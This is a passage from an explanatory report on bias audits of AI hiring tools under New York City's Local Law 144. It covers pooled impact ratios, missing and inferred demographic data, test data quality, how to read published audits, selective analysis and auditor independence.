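Small samples also produce false alarms. Suppose an employer has 20 jobs, each with 50 applicants from each of two groups, and a fair tool that selects 30% of applicants on average, whatever their group. By chance alone, about nine of the 20 jobs will have a ratio below 0.8. Pooling all 20 jobs gives 1,000 applicants per group and cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1%. If the tool behaves the same way in every job, pooling gives a far better estimate of its effect.

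An auditor can check that assumption before relying on the pooled figure. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be B's rate divided by A's in each of two jobs, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the standard errors of their logarithms, from the same square-root formula as the confidence interval for an impact ratio. The test is

*z* = (ln *R*₁ − ln *R*₂) / √(*e*₁² + *e*₂²).

In the case with opposite gaps, *z* is about 12, so the two jobs clearly differ and a single ratio can't describe both. When jobs have few candidates, the test will often miss real differences, so a low *z* doesn't prove that pooling is safe.

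There is also a way to combine jobs without comparing people who applied for different ones. The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard tool in medical statistics, compares the groups within each job and then averages the comparisons:

Σ(*x*_B *n*_A / *N*) / Σ(*x*_A *n*_B / *N*).

Here *x* is the number selected from a group, *n* the number who applied and *N* the total for the job, and the sums run over all jobs. The formula gives 0.71 when group B is behind in both jobs and 1.00 when neither job has a gap, correcting both errors caused by applicants' choice of job. It still gives 1.00 for opposite gaps, because they cancel in any average. A small employer could reasonably publish only the combined figure. An employer with thousands of applicants for a job has no statistical reason to omit that job's ratio, although the law allows it.

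### What auditors used in practice

Of the 44 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used historical data, meaning records of real applicants, and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't identify the type for the other 9%. They often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit, and for 62% of the audits they couldn't identify the job. An applicant for a teller position might not know whether the results describe tellers at that employer or software engineers at another company.

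Yearly audits didn't always use new data. The researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these successors used more recent records, alone or combined with the old ones, while others appeared to cover the same period as the 2023 report.

The quality of test data varied greatly. In one audit, by Conductor AI for Landed, the applicants' scores came from a Python function that generates random numbers. If the auditor draws every group's scores from the same range, each group has the same chance of scoring above the median, and the ratios differ from 1.00 only by luck. The ratios would look the same even if the tool rejected every woman. Another audit, of an image analysis system sold by HackerRank, used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. The tool may have treated every group alike in that test, but the result is weak evidence of how it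 treats real applicants unless the test data resembled them.

Test data can be useful if the auditor runs the actual tool on them. A vendor might ask volunteers to take an assessment, or run its résumé screener on applications sent to a different employer. The Institute for Workplace Equality suggested using data from pilot or validation studies, and asked the Department whether simulated data would also be acceptable. The software company retrain.ai also raised questions about the definition of test data, according to DCWP's page for the rule. The Department answered in its FAQ that it had set no requirements for test data, to leave room for best practices to develop. The summary must state where the data came from, so readers can at least find out if the scores were random.

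Gerchick and colleagues also found apparently identical results in audits posted by different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, a large vendor of hiring assessments, and parts of their tables matched. In one case, Pfizer's figures for men and women were identical to figures in Burlington's audit for interns and recent graduates. The researchers call these "silent duplicates" because the repetition is not disclosed in the reports. They counted two results as duplicates only if the tool, demographic group and number of applications matched, and normally also the impact ratio and the dates of the data.

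Some results also appeared more than once within a report, under different cutoffs. This can happen innocently. For example, if nobody in a very small group reaches the top two of three tiers, its selection rate is zero whether the cutoff is above or below the middle tier. All the duplicates were in audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group, and all but one concerned HireVue tools. The researchers couldn't establish the cause, but suggest pooling, a shared underlying audit or coincidence as possible explanations.

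Employers can legally post the same pooled results if each one gave the auditor its records or had never used the tool. The number of published reports then overstates the evidence, because four employers' reports may contain only one independent analysis. This could become common in a market with a few large vendors. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms in May 2023. If all of those companies posted one pooled audit, their more than 60 reports would contain a single set of ratios.

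## When applicants' race and sex are unknown

An impact ratio can include only people whose race or sex the auditor knows. Applicants normally supply this information by answering optional questions. Criteria, a vendor of hiring tests, tells candidates in *Candidate Demographic Questions* that their answers help it check whether its assessments are fair to people of all ages, races and genders. Many applicants leave such questions blank or never see them. In the pymetrics data, about 60% had no race on record.

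When the federal government introduced its workforce report in 1966, it told employers to judge employees' race by looking at them and discouraged asking them directly, as the EEOC (2026) recounts in its proposal to abolish the report. The government made self-identification the preferred method in 2005. Visual classification would hardly work for automated screening, since the company's staff may never see the people the tool rejects.

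### Who answers and who doesn't

The EEOC, citing a law review article, notes that employees may object to being classified because they fear discrimination or consider their race private. Employers may worry about staff morale or lawsuits. An auditor can also lack data because the employer never asked or the vendor never received the answers.

Missing answers don't necessarily distort the ratio. Suppose 90% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants give their race, but within each group the people the tool selects are just as likely to answer as the people it rejects. The auditor has fewer Black applicants to count, so the ratio is less precise, but both selection rates are still right on average.

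The ratio becomes misleading when answering the demographic questions is related to the outcome. For example, people who fill in every field may also write more thorough résumés, and people who struggle with a test may quit before they reach the questions. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.80. Suppose also that 70% of the men answer, whether selected or rejected, while 80% of the selected women answer but only 60% of the rejected women do. The auditor sees 350 selections among 700 men and 320 among 680 women, and reports a ratio of 0.94.

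In general, a group's observed odds of selection (the number selected divided by the number rejected) are

true odds × (share of selected members who answer / share of rejected members who answer).

For the women, the true odds are 400/600 = 0.67, and the second factor is 0.80/0.60 = 1.33. The observed odds are therefore 0.89, which gives a selection rate of 47% instead of the true 40%.

The auditor can't calculate the second factor but can compare selection rates. The tool selected 49% of the people who answered and 37% of the 620 who didn't, which is a warning sign. New York requires the summary to state how many people are in the unknown category, but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report both numbers.

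### How far the missing applicants could move a ratio

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the published ratios could change if the auditors had known everyone's race and sex. Let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. At one extreme, all of them belong to the group in question and the tool rejected them all. At the other, they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. The group's selection rate must then lie between

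selected / (known + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (known + *x*).

Suppose the tool selected 80 of a group's 200 known members, the comparison group's selection rate is 0.45, and the race and sex of another 100 applicants are unknown. The reported ratio is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89. If all 100 belong to the group, its selection rate could be as low as 80/300 = 0.27 if none of them were selected, or as high as 180/300 = 0.60 if all of them were. The bounds on the ratio are therefore 0.59 and 1.33. The table shows how these bounds change with what the auditor knows or assumes.

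| The 100 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any number may belong to the group, with any results | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| Any number may belong to it, but the tool selected 42 of the 100 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Exactly 20 belong to it, with any results | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| Those who belong to it fared like its known members | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The second row requires only a number the auditor already has. The third would apply if the group made up 20% of both the known and the unknown applicants.

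The gap between the highest and lowest selection rates is always *x*/(known + *x*), or 33 percentage points here. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If every number in the example were a hundred times larger, chance would hardly matter, but the bounds would still be 0.59 and 1.33.

The auditor could also ask how different the applicants with missing data would have to be for the ratio to fall below four-fifths. If all 100 belonged to the group, the ratio would fall that low only if the tool had selected fewer than 28 of them, compared with 40% of the known members, which is a large but not absurd difference. If only 20 belonged to the group, the ratio would stay above four-fifths even if the tool had rejected all 20.

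In 83% of the published audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits had far more applicants with missing data than with complete data. The other 17% aren't necessarily complete, because some audits don't make clear how much data is missing. In audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to the group the ratio was for. The figure was 28% if those applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the applicants with complete data.

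Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools fail the four-fifths rule, and both include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published. The extreme assumption is almost never true, and it can't be true of two groups in the same table at once. The milder assumption specifies which groups the missing people belong to, but not their results. If their results had matched those of the known members of their groups, no ratio would change. The team reviewed research on demographic data in employment and concluded that even the milder assumption was unlikely to hold in practice.

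The researchers call the bounds demonstrative, partly because they hold the comparison group's rate fixed. A ratio of 1.33 can't appear in an audit that follows the city's formula, because the group would then have the highest rate and become the comparison group. The ratio could also fall below the lower bound of 0.59. Suppose the comparison group's rate of 0.45 came from 45 selections among 100 people. If 50 of the unknown applicants were rejected members of the first group and the other 50 were selected members of the comparison group, the first group's rate would be 80/250 = 0.32 and the comparison group's would be 95/150 = 0.63, for a ratio of 0.51.

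For very small groups, the bounds are practically useless. If three of a group's four known members were selected and another 100 applicants are of unknown race or sex, the group's selection rate could be anything from 3% to 99%.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

An analyst who doesn't know people's race can try to estimate it. The best-known US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used it to look for discrimination in car loans, where lenders generally may not ask about race.

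The method starts with the racial makeup of everyone who has the person's surname and updates it with the person's address:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

The last term is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. In a made-up example with only two groups, 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population.

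| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share of the group living in the area | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Product | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |
| Probability after dividing by the total | 67% | 33% |

Judging by surname alone, the applicant was probably white, but adding the address made it more likely that the applicant was not. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighborhood are unrelated. It also assumes that applicants resemble the census population, which may be wrong for a job that attracts recent graduates from all over the country.

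Estimating race from surnames and addresses produces some predictable errors. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the method depends heavily on the address to tell them apart and works poorly in mixed neighborhoods. People who take a spouse's name can appear to belong to the spouse's group. Names are weak evidence of whether someone is multiracial or Native American.

The effect of misclassification on an impact ratio depends on who is misclassified. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a true ratio of 0.80. If a random fifth of the people labeled Black are white and a random fifth of those labeled white are Black, the measured rates are 42% for people labeled Black and 48% for people labeled white. The measured ratio is then 0.88, which understates the disparity because each labeled group includes both Black and white applicants.

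The method can also overstate a disparity with the same true ratio. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants of each race, and half of the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighborhoods. The tool advances 30% of those 500 and 50% of everyone else, perhaps because it penalizes long commutes. If the method recognizes only those 500 as Black and labels all the others white, the measured rates are 30% and 50%, and the ratio is 0.60.

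Analysts can avoid labels by using the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant in the table counts as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. But if a tool favors white applicants over Black applicants with the same surname and street, weighting splits both groups' results between the races in the same proportions, which hides the difference. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on mortgage applications, using location as the proxy for race. Assigning labels generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the probability required for a label, while weighting tended to understate it.

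### New York's ban and Colorado's draft

New York's DCWP says in its FAQ that "imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit". It gives no reason, but the ban prevents an auditor from trying several inference methods and publishing the results with the best ratios. Employers that don't collect demographic data may use test data if the auditor decides there is too little historical data. An employer can therefore avoid an audit of its own applicants by never asking for their race and sex.

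At least one published audit used inferred data anyway. HackerRank had no self-declared race or sex for the people its plagiarism detector had assessed, so it estimated both from their names with open-source software. It said it chose software that didn't require sending data to another vendor because of its data protection contracts with customers. The auditor, BABL AI, noted that the result would probably count as "test data", left it to the Department to decide whether it did, and passed the tool in July 2024. The Department's guidance, which makes no exception for test data, was more than a year old by then, although HackerRank had run its tests shortly before the guidance appeared.

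The audit's race table illustrates the method's weaknesses. It lists three Native American applicants out of about 5,200 and has no row for people of two or more races. It also leaves out another 1,053 people whose race remained unknown. For Black applicants, the rates in the table give a ratio of 0.89. Assuming every inferred label is correct, the formula for the bounds puts the ratio between 0.45 and 1.02 if any or all of the unknown applicants could be Black, and between 0.74 and 0.93 if Black applicants make up the same share of them as of the known ones. These figures are approximate because the audit's totals by sex and by race don't match.

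Colorado's insurance regulator took the opposite approach. A 2021 state law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, among other characteristics. In 2023 the regulator drafted a testing rule under which life insurers would estimate applicants' race from their first names, surnames and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums. Insurers generally don't ask about race, so a rule requiring self-reported data would have left them with almost no data to test.

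Colorado's testing rule, which proposed the kind of inference that New York bans, was still a draft in 2025. A separate Colorado rule on how insurers oversee their models has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025.

An outright ban on inferred estimates seems too strict when most applicants' race is unknown. An auditor could publish the self-reported ratio with its bounds and add an inferred estimate, clearly labeled, as a check. But the inferred estimate shouldn't replace the self-reported ratio, because a reader can't tell from the table whether errors have made the estimate too high or too low.

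### The risks of holding the data

Applicants have good reasons to be cautious about disclosing their race and sex. A recruiter might see their answers, or the data might leak. Published tables must also show every group's size and selection rate, which can expose people in very small groups. HackerRank's audit lists one Native American woman with a selection rate of 100%. Anyone who knew who she was could learn that the software hadn't flagged her for plagiarism, though her race and sex were guesses based on her name.

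Having demographic data also creates legal risks for employers. The EEOC argues that companies with the data may start favoring some groups to correct an imbalance, because they fear enforcement or mistakenly believe the law requires equal outcomes. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told Hsu that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its employees' race and sex, and that it is unlawful for the data to motivate a decision even in part. An employer that lowered the cutoff for one group after seeing a low ratio would risk breaking the law.

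But an employer without data on applicants' race and sex may be unable to find out that its software disadvantages a group, and applicants will have trouble proving it even if they suspect it. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against ending the federal report, said that erasing data won't erase discrimination and will make it harder to prove.

The case for measuring seems stronger, mainly because employers can reduce the risks of holding the data. They can store the answers separately from applications, hide them from recruiters, and give the auditor a file with no names. An employer that finds a low ratio can look for a different test or remove an irrelevant criterion for everyone, without treating any applicant differently because of race. Applicants wrongly rejected by an unmeasured tool have no similar protection.

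### The end of the EEO-1 report

New York takes its audit categories from the EEO-1, the federal workforce report that the EEOC voted to end on December 8, 2026. Tens of thousands of companies had to file the report, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026).

The decision doesn't directly reduce the applicant data available to auditors, because the EEO-1 counted employees, not applicants. Private employers also generally had to file it only if they had at least 100 employees. The Uniform Guidelines separately require employers to keep demographic records, and DirectEmployers (2026) noted in July that the EEOC's proposal didn't affect that requirement. State and local rules on keeping and reporting data also remain in force, according to Employment Law Worldview (2026).

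The decision creates a problem for the city's rules, which require figures for each category that employers must report to the EEOC. Once employers no longer have to report any, an employer could argue that the audit has no required categories either. The city could reply that it adopted the categories as they stood when it wrote the rules. The Department could settle this by listing the categories itself, but the law also refers to "component 1" of the federal report, so the City Council may have to amend the law as well.

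If the city writes its own list of categories, it won't have to copy the federal one, which has changed several times. The first federal form had four minority groups, none of which included people with origins in Southeast Asia. Related federal forms counted them as white in the early 1970s, and the EEOC moved them to "Asian or Pacific Islander" in 1978. The federal categories are also broad. The EEOC points out that they don't allow a comparison between Koreans and Indians, for example, so an audit using them would miss a tool that favored one over the other. Narrower categories would reveal more, but they would create smaller groups and make new audits harder to compare with old ones.

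Data on employees may become scarcer too. The EEOC proposed to drop both the EEO-1 report and its record-keeping rules. Large companies have routinely recorded their employees' race and sex for that report, and an auditor would need this data to audit a promotion tool, which Local Law 144 also covers. Gerchick and colleagues found no audits that dealt only with promotion tools, so the immediate loss would be small. But companies that stop asking employees for their race and sex might also drop the questions from their application forms, which would increase the number of applicants in hiring audits whose race and sex are unknown.

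The EEOC's legal argument could eventually matter more than the missing form. In its proposal, the agency argued that making employers classify people by race is itself a racial classification by the government, and that collecting such data without an allegation of discrimination may violate the Constitution. New York City also requires figures by race from employers that haven't been accused of discrimination. The city could answer that its law doesn't force employers to classify anyone, since people who decline to answer count as unknown.

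## Reading a published audit report

A published audit consists of a few tables and some explanatory text, from which the reader has to work out what choices the auditor made. It's better to check which tool, job, applicants and cutoff the impact ratios describe before reading the ratios themselves, because they mean little without those details. Gerchick and colleagues examined these details in all 116 audits in their collection and found that many were missing or wrong.

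### Which tool, and for which job

A vendor may sell several AI tools, so its name alone doesn't identify the one audited. Eightfold, which sells hiring software, published an audit of its Matching Model in March 2026, and BABL AI finished a separate audit of Eightfold's AI Interviewer that June. An applicant who spoke to the AI Interviewer would learn nothing about that tool from the March audit.

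A version number would also help, because vendors update their software, but the law doesn't require one. When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits of the same tools from 2023 and 2024, they had trouble telling whether a tool had changed. A higher ratio in the second year could have come from better software, different applicants or chance.

The law requires the date the employer began using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86% of the audits. With that date, a reader could check whether the employer had used the tool before it was audited. Some of the dates may be missing because vendors posted some of these audits, and a vendor has no single date of first use.

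An audit's date matters because an employer can rely on the audit for only a year, but the date can be unclear. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) dates the Matching Model audit March 3 and the signature March 26, while Eightfold's page about the model gives March 6. The difference is probably harmless, but it would matter to someone checking whether an employer had renewed its audit on time.

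The job was missing from 62% of the audits, which the law allows. Some titles indicate roughly which jobs the results cover. The auditor DCI Consulting Group published results for HireVue's adaptability assessment under "All Jobs" and separately under "Intern or new college graduate jobs". For an experienced applicant, the first is an average that may hide large differences between jobs, and the second is irrelevant.

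### Whose data, and from when

An audit on an employer's website may contain little or none of that employer's data. Jump Trading hosts a copy of BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), and the title page shows that BABL AI prepared it for Eightfold. This can be legal because the city allows pooled audits. A reader should look for a statement of which employers supplied the data and in what proportions.

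The sizes of the groups can also suggest where the data came from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino noticed published audits whose mix of groups suggested that the data weren't from New York City. Using data from elsewhere is allowed, but results from a pool with very few Black or Hispanic applicants may not reliably show how a tool treats New Yorkers.

PwC's *Independent Bias Audit* (2026) is more informative than most. It lists 95,715 application records from June 1, 2025 to April 6, 2026, and states that PwC had not yet deployed the tool when the audit finished on May 21. It calls the records "historic data", but the city defines historical data as data from an employer's use of the tool, so applications from before PwC deployed it would be test data. What the ratios measure therefore depends on how the auditor determined that an application had "passed". They describe the tool if the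 auditor ran it on the old applications, but if "passed" records what PwC's earlier process decided, they describe that process instead.

Test data need particular attention, since in one audit the scores were random numbers.

### Who is missing

Readers can check whether the people whose race or sex is unknown outnumber the people in the table. If they do, the published ratio could be far from the true one. A group can also be missing altogether. PwC had no data on applicants in two categories, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and Native American or Alaska Native, so its audit provides no evidence about how the tool treats them.

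### The comparator and the arithmetic

Under the city's formula no ratio can be above 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that was. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools at four employers (JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington). DCI explained in the reports that it had combined results in a way that sometimes made the comparison group different from the one with the highest rate. The 54% therefore mostly reflects one firm's method rather than widespread incompetence.

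The only other audit with ratios above 1, from the data company ZoomInfo, appeared to choose its comparison group from those that made up more than 2% of the data. This prevents a handful of people from being used as the comparison group, but it departs from the city's formula and can make the other ratios look better.

A reader can correct the ratios in a table by dividing each one by the largest, as long as they all use the same comparison group. Suppose Asian applicants have a ratio of 0.90 and multiracial applicants have 1.20. The city's formula would give Asian applicants 0.90/1.20 = 0.75, which is below four-fifths. This doesn't work if the auditor averaged ratios from several jobs with different comparison groups.

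The reader should then check that each selection rate equals the number selected divided by the number who applied. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which some rates didn't match. Rounding plausibly explained some of the discrepancies, but others had no clear explanation. The researchers recorded the figures as published because they couldn't know which number was wrong.

Rounding can distort the ratio of selection rates when a tool selects few people. Rates of 1.6% and 2.4% both become 0.02 when rounded to two decimal places, so the ratio of the rounded rates is 1.00, but the true ratio is 0.67. Anyone with the counts can avoid this error by calculating the ratio from them.

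Readers may also want to check whether being "selected" is a good outcome for the candidate. A plagiarism detector, for example, could count either the candidates it flags or those it clears as selected. Gerchick and colleagues excluded HackerRank's plagiarism detector and image analysis system from their analysis of ratios because they judged that selection wasn't the preferred outcome for those tools.

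### How common low ratios are

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. When the researchers counted the tables by sex, by race and by both together separately, 23% of the tables contained a ratio that low, and none of those was a table by sex alone.

The 53% counts audits with at least one ratio below 0.8, so it can be consistent with *Null Compliance*, which found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. An audit contains up to 20 comparisons. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits with 20 comparisons would contain at least one low ratio. The two studies also covered different audits.

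For the same reason, the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate. Chance alone can easily push a small group's ratio below four-fifths. In 41% of the results with a low ratio, a group of nonwhite applicants had less than four-fifths of the rate of white applicants. In the other 59%, the leading group and the one behind varied with no clear pattern. Small samples would produce roughly this variation, but so would tools that favor different groups in different jobs. The count of low ratios also leaves out any audits that employers chose not to publish.

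### Which cutoff

If a tool scores applicants, the report should state the score an applicant needed to count as successful. This is usually the median, which may be far below the score an employer requires. Some HireVue audits divide applicants into three tiers and give results for two cutoffs. The first counts only the top tier as successful, and the second counts the top two. An applicant who knows that an employer interviews only the top tier should use the results for the first cutoff.

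Small differences in wording can also change the reported rates. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) defines the scoring rate for its AI Interviewer as the share of a group who scored "at or above" the median. The city's rule counts only people above it, so the two definitions can give noticeably different rates if many applicants tie at the median.

The same page lists job descriptions, interview questionnaires and scoring criteria as settings that users can change and that affect the output. This disclosure is useful because it shows that an employer with different questions may get different ratios from the same product.

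### What "passed" means

Many readers will look for a verdict, and some auditors and vendors supply one even though the law sets no passing mark. Gerchick and colleagues give several examples:

- A dashboard by the auditor Warden AI for Beamery, a recruiting software company, used green, yellow and red labels. Every result was green, meaning "clear", and all of them came from test data.
- Sense, another vendor, wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group.
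- BABL AI gave Eightfold's Matching Model passes in 2023 and 2024, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of the applicants the tool had assessed. The researchers found no published audit by the firm that recorded a failure of any kind.

Such claims are still common. Eightfold published the numbers from its March 2026 audit and promised "no summaries, no spin", but it announced "We passed" above the results. *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' summary for job applicants, says that the yearly audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". An audit can help an employer comply with Local Law 144, but it can't ensure that a tool complies with the laws against discrimination.

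*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written by six people who work at BABL AI, explains BABL AI's method in unusual detail and includes the full list of criteria. The client normally runs the tests and submits evidence, and the auditor decides whether the evidence is genuine and meets each criterion. The criteria cover the impact ratios, who at the client company is accountable for bias, and whether the company has assessed the risks.

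A tool with a ratio below 0.8 can still pass, but the client must show "justification for why the disfavored group is disadvantaged". A tool with a ratio of 0.5 could therefore pass if the auditor accepted the explanation. A "pass" means that the client met the auditor's criteria, but most applicants would probably take it to mean that the tool treats groups equally.

The criteria are stricter than the law in other respects. Clients must calculate the uncertainty of the ratios, test whether gaps in selection rates are statistically significant, and justify their choice of data. Lam and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple pass or fail could be hard to interpret while the industry has not agreed on what it means.

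Readers should check the auditor's opinion and the list of what was out of scope rather than rely on the label. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), on the AI Interviewer, has a section headed "Emphasis of Matter". Financial auditors use that heading for something important that doesn't change their opinion, so the paragraph under it can be the most useful one in a favorable report.

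### Selective analysis

A report can be complete and arithmetically correct but still mislead if someone tried several analyses and published the most favorable one. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report one that happens to be statistically significant. The term covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate manipulation. A company that tests ten models and keeps the one with the smallest gap has partly selected for luck, even if it only wanted to be fair.

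They demonstrated the problem with four kinds of model trained on mortgage data from Boston. They randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times, and each time measured the gap between the rates at which each model gave men and women a positive result. All the models had been trained to reduce that gap. The last column below shows the split most favorable to logistic regression.

| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap in one chosen split |
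|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average, but a firm could present it as the fairest by reporting only the chosen split.

A model can also look fair in one place and not in another. Black and colleagues trained several models to predict income in California. The support vector machine had the smallest gap there, at 3.3 points, but in Tennessee its gap was 11.5 points and logistic regression did best. A vendor could therefore get a better result by choosing where its test data came from.

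Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that the same model can get very different fairness scores depending on how it is evaluated. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a related tactic, in which a firm reports the metrics on which its algorithm does well and leaves out the others. New York largely prevents this tactic by prescribing the metric, but the firm and its auditor can still choose the period, the jobs, the employers whose data are pooled and often the cutoff.

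### The best of five periods

Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.78, just below four-fifths. The auditor could use data from any of several periods, and each period's estimate has a standard error of 0.05. A sample of 620 men and 620 women would give about that standard error if the tool selected 50% of the men and 39% of the women.

An estimate reaches 0.80 if chance raises it by at least 0.02, or 0.4 standard errors. This happens about 34% of the time, so any one period falls short about 66% of the time. If the periods are independent and someone publishes the best of *k*, the chance that the published ratio is at least 0.80 is

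1 − 0.655ᵏ.

| Periods to choose from | Chance that the best reaches 0.80 | Average value of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 57% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 72% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.86 |

With five periods, the tool passes 88% of the time, although it has not changed and every number in the published table is accurate. If the auditor had averaged all five estimates instead, the standard error would have fallen to about 0.022, and the average would have reached 0.80 only 19% of the time.

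Choosing among periods mainly helps tools close to the threshold. If the true ratio were 0.65, even the best of five periods would reach 0.80 less than 1% of the time. Overlapping periods help less, because their estimates tend to rise and fall together. Other choices, such as joining a large pool, can hide much larger gaps.

A reader can't see the analyses that a firm discarded, because the law doesn't require anyone to disclose them. But some signs should prompt questions:

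- The data period starts or ends at an odd date, or ended long before the audit.
- The period, jobs or cutoff differ from those in the previous year's audit, and the report gives no reason.
- The table contains far fewer applicants than the employer is likely to have had.

Each can have an innocent explanation. PwC's period ends on April 6, a seemingly arbitrary date, but the audit finished about six weeks later, so the auditor may have used the most recent records available. Eightfold's data for the AI Interviewer cover all of 2025, a natural choice that gives less reason for suspicion.

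Researchers with many audits can check whether a lot of the published ratios are just above 0.80 and very few just below, which no single report would show. Selective analysis would be one likely explanation for that pattern, but it could also appear if vendors adjusted their tools to clear the threshold or employers withheld low results.

### How auditors get their data

The best evidence about what happens before publication comes from *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. The researchers invited 42 people, and some firms with published audits declined to take part. The interviews cover only the first six months of enforcement, so auditors' practices may have changed since.

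Getting data was a major obstacle for auditors, because vendors often hold the records. One auditor called vendors' cooperation "key" and described having to be aggressive to get the data. Others said that nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers kept them from getting the data they needed.

Auditors also depended on what clients chose to provide. One said that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after the initial results showed a problem. Another compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with denial: "we must have given you the wrong data". The client may well be right, and correcting a mistake is good practice. But if clients look for errors only when the result is bad, the published ratios will be too favorable on average, even if nobody intends to deceive.

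Deliberate manipulation would also be easy. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that, with so little guidance on sampling, someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors said they would never do this, and the interviews contain no estimate of how often such manipulation happens.

When the client runs the tests, earlier attempts are harder to detect. An auditor who watches the client repeat the final calculation can confirm the result, but won't necessarily learn about four earlier calculations with different data. Lam and colleagues defend having the client run the tests because auditors who run tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them, but they concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

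### Who counts as an auditor, and who pays

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried out audits, some advised on reducing bias, and some certified that others had done an audit properly. Several did more than one of these. They had backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. A few rejected the title of auditor because they gave advice, which they thought auditors shouldn't do.

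Others saw no conflict between auditing and advice. One said that working closely with clients on their data allowed a better audit. Two pointed out that US law prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The researchers also heard that some early audits had been done in-house, on the theory that a separate department counted as independent. The city's rules don't allow people who work for the employer to serve as auditors, so such audits wouldn't comply.

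The client chooses and pays the auditor, and many of the auditors had worked with their clients before. Two interviewees thought the payment could compromise independence. Two others said advising companies on responsible AI was more lucrative than helping them get an audit, which gives a firm another reason to keep its clients happy. Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor likely to be lenient. They add that little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and that a firm with stricter standards of independence than the law requires risks losing business. They have a commercial interest in how the market develops, but here they are criticizing their own industry.

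The published audits contain little sign of companies switching auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to 13 reports from 2023, and 11 of them had the same auditor as before. One tool, Covey, moved from Conductor AI to Idiro Analytics, and neither report on the remaining tool named its auditor. But a company could have compared auditors before its first audit, and a company happy with a lenient auditor would have no reason to switch. To find out how much payment by the client affects the results, researchers would have to vary who pays, as field experiments in other industries have done.

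### The auditors' defense

Auditors can fairly reply that they didn't write the rules. The city chose the median, allowed pooling, set no passing mark and required only a short public summary. An auditor who reports exactly those figures has done what the law requires, and one who demanded more could lose the client to a cheaper competitor. Some firms do go further, as BABL AI's extra criteria show.

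They also argue that clients learn from work the public never sees. Several people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said the law had given companies a reason to improve how they manage data and AI. One said the audit gave a client's staff a shared document about the system and a vocabulary for discussing it. Another told clients it was their "golden opportunity" to change things. In the account of the stages of grief, clients eventually accepted the result. An employer that then quietly replaced a biased tool would have helped applicants without publishing anything.

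This is plausible, but the evidence comes from people who sell the service, and outsiders can't check whether clients fixed the problems the auditors found. Groves and colleagues saw no evidence that outcomes for job candidates had much influence on the audits. One interviewee said that candidates' needs were very different from a company's and that it wasn't the firm's job to satisfy both.

### Warning signs

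| Sign in the report | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| No date of first use | A required detail is missing | Whether the tool is biased |
| No job named, or "all jobs" | The ratios may be averages over very different jobs | How the tool treats applicants for a particular job |
| The same figures in another employer's report | The employers probably share data or an analysis | That either of them broke the law |
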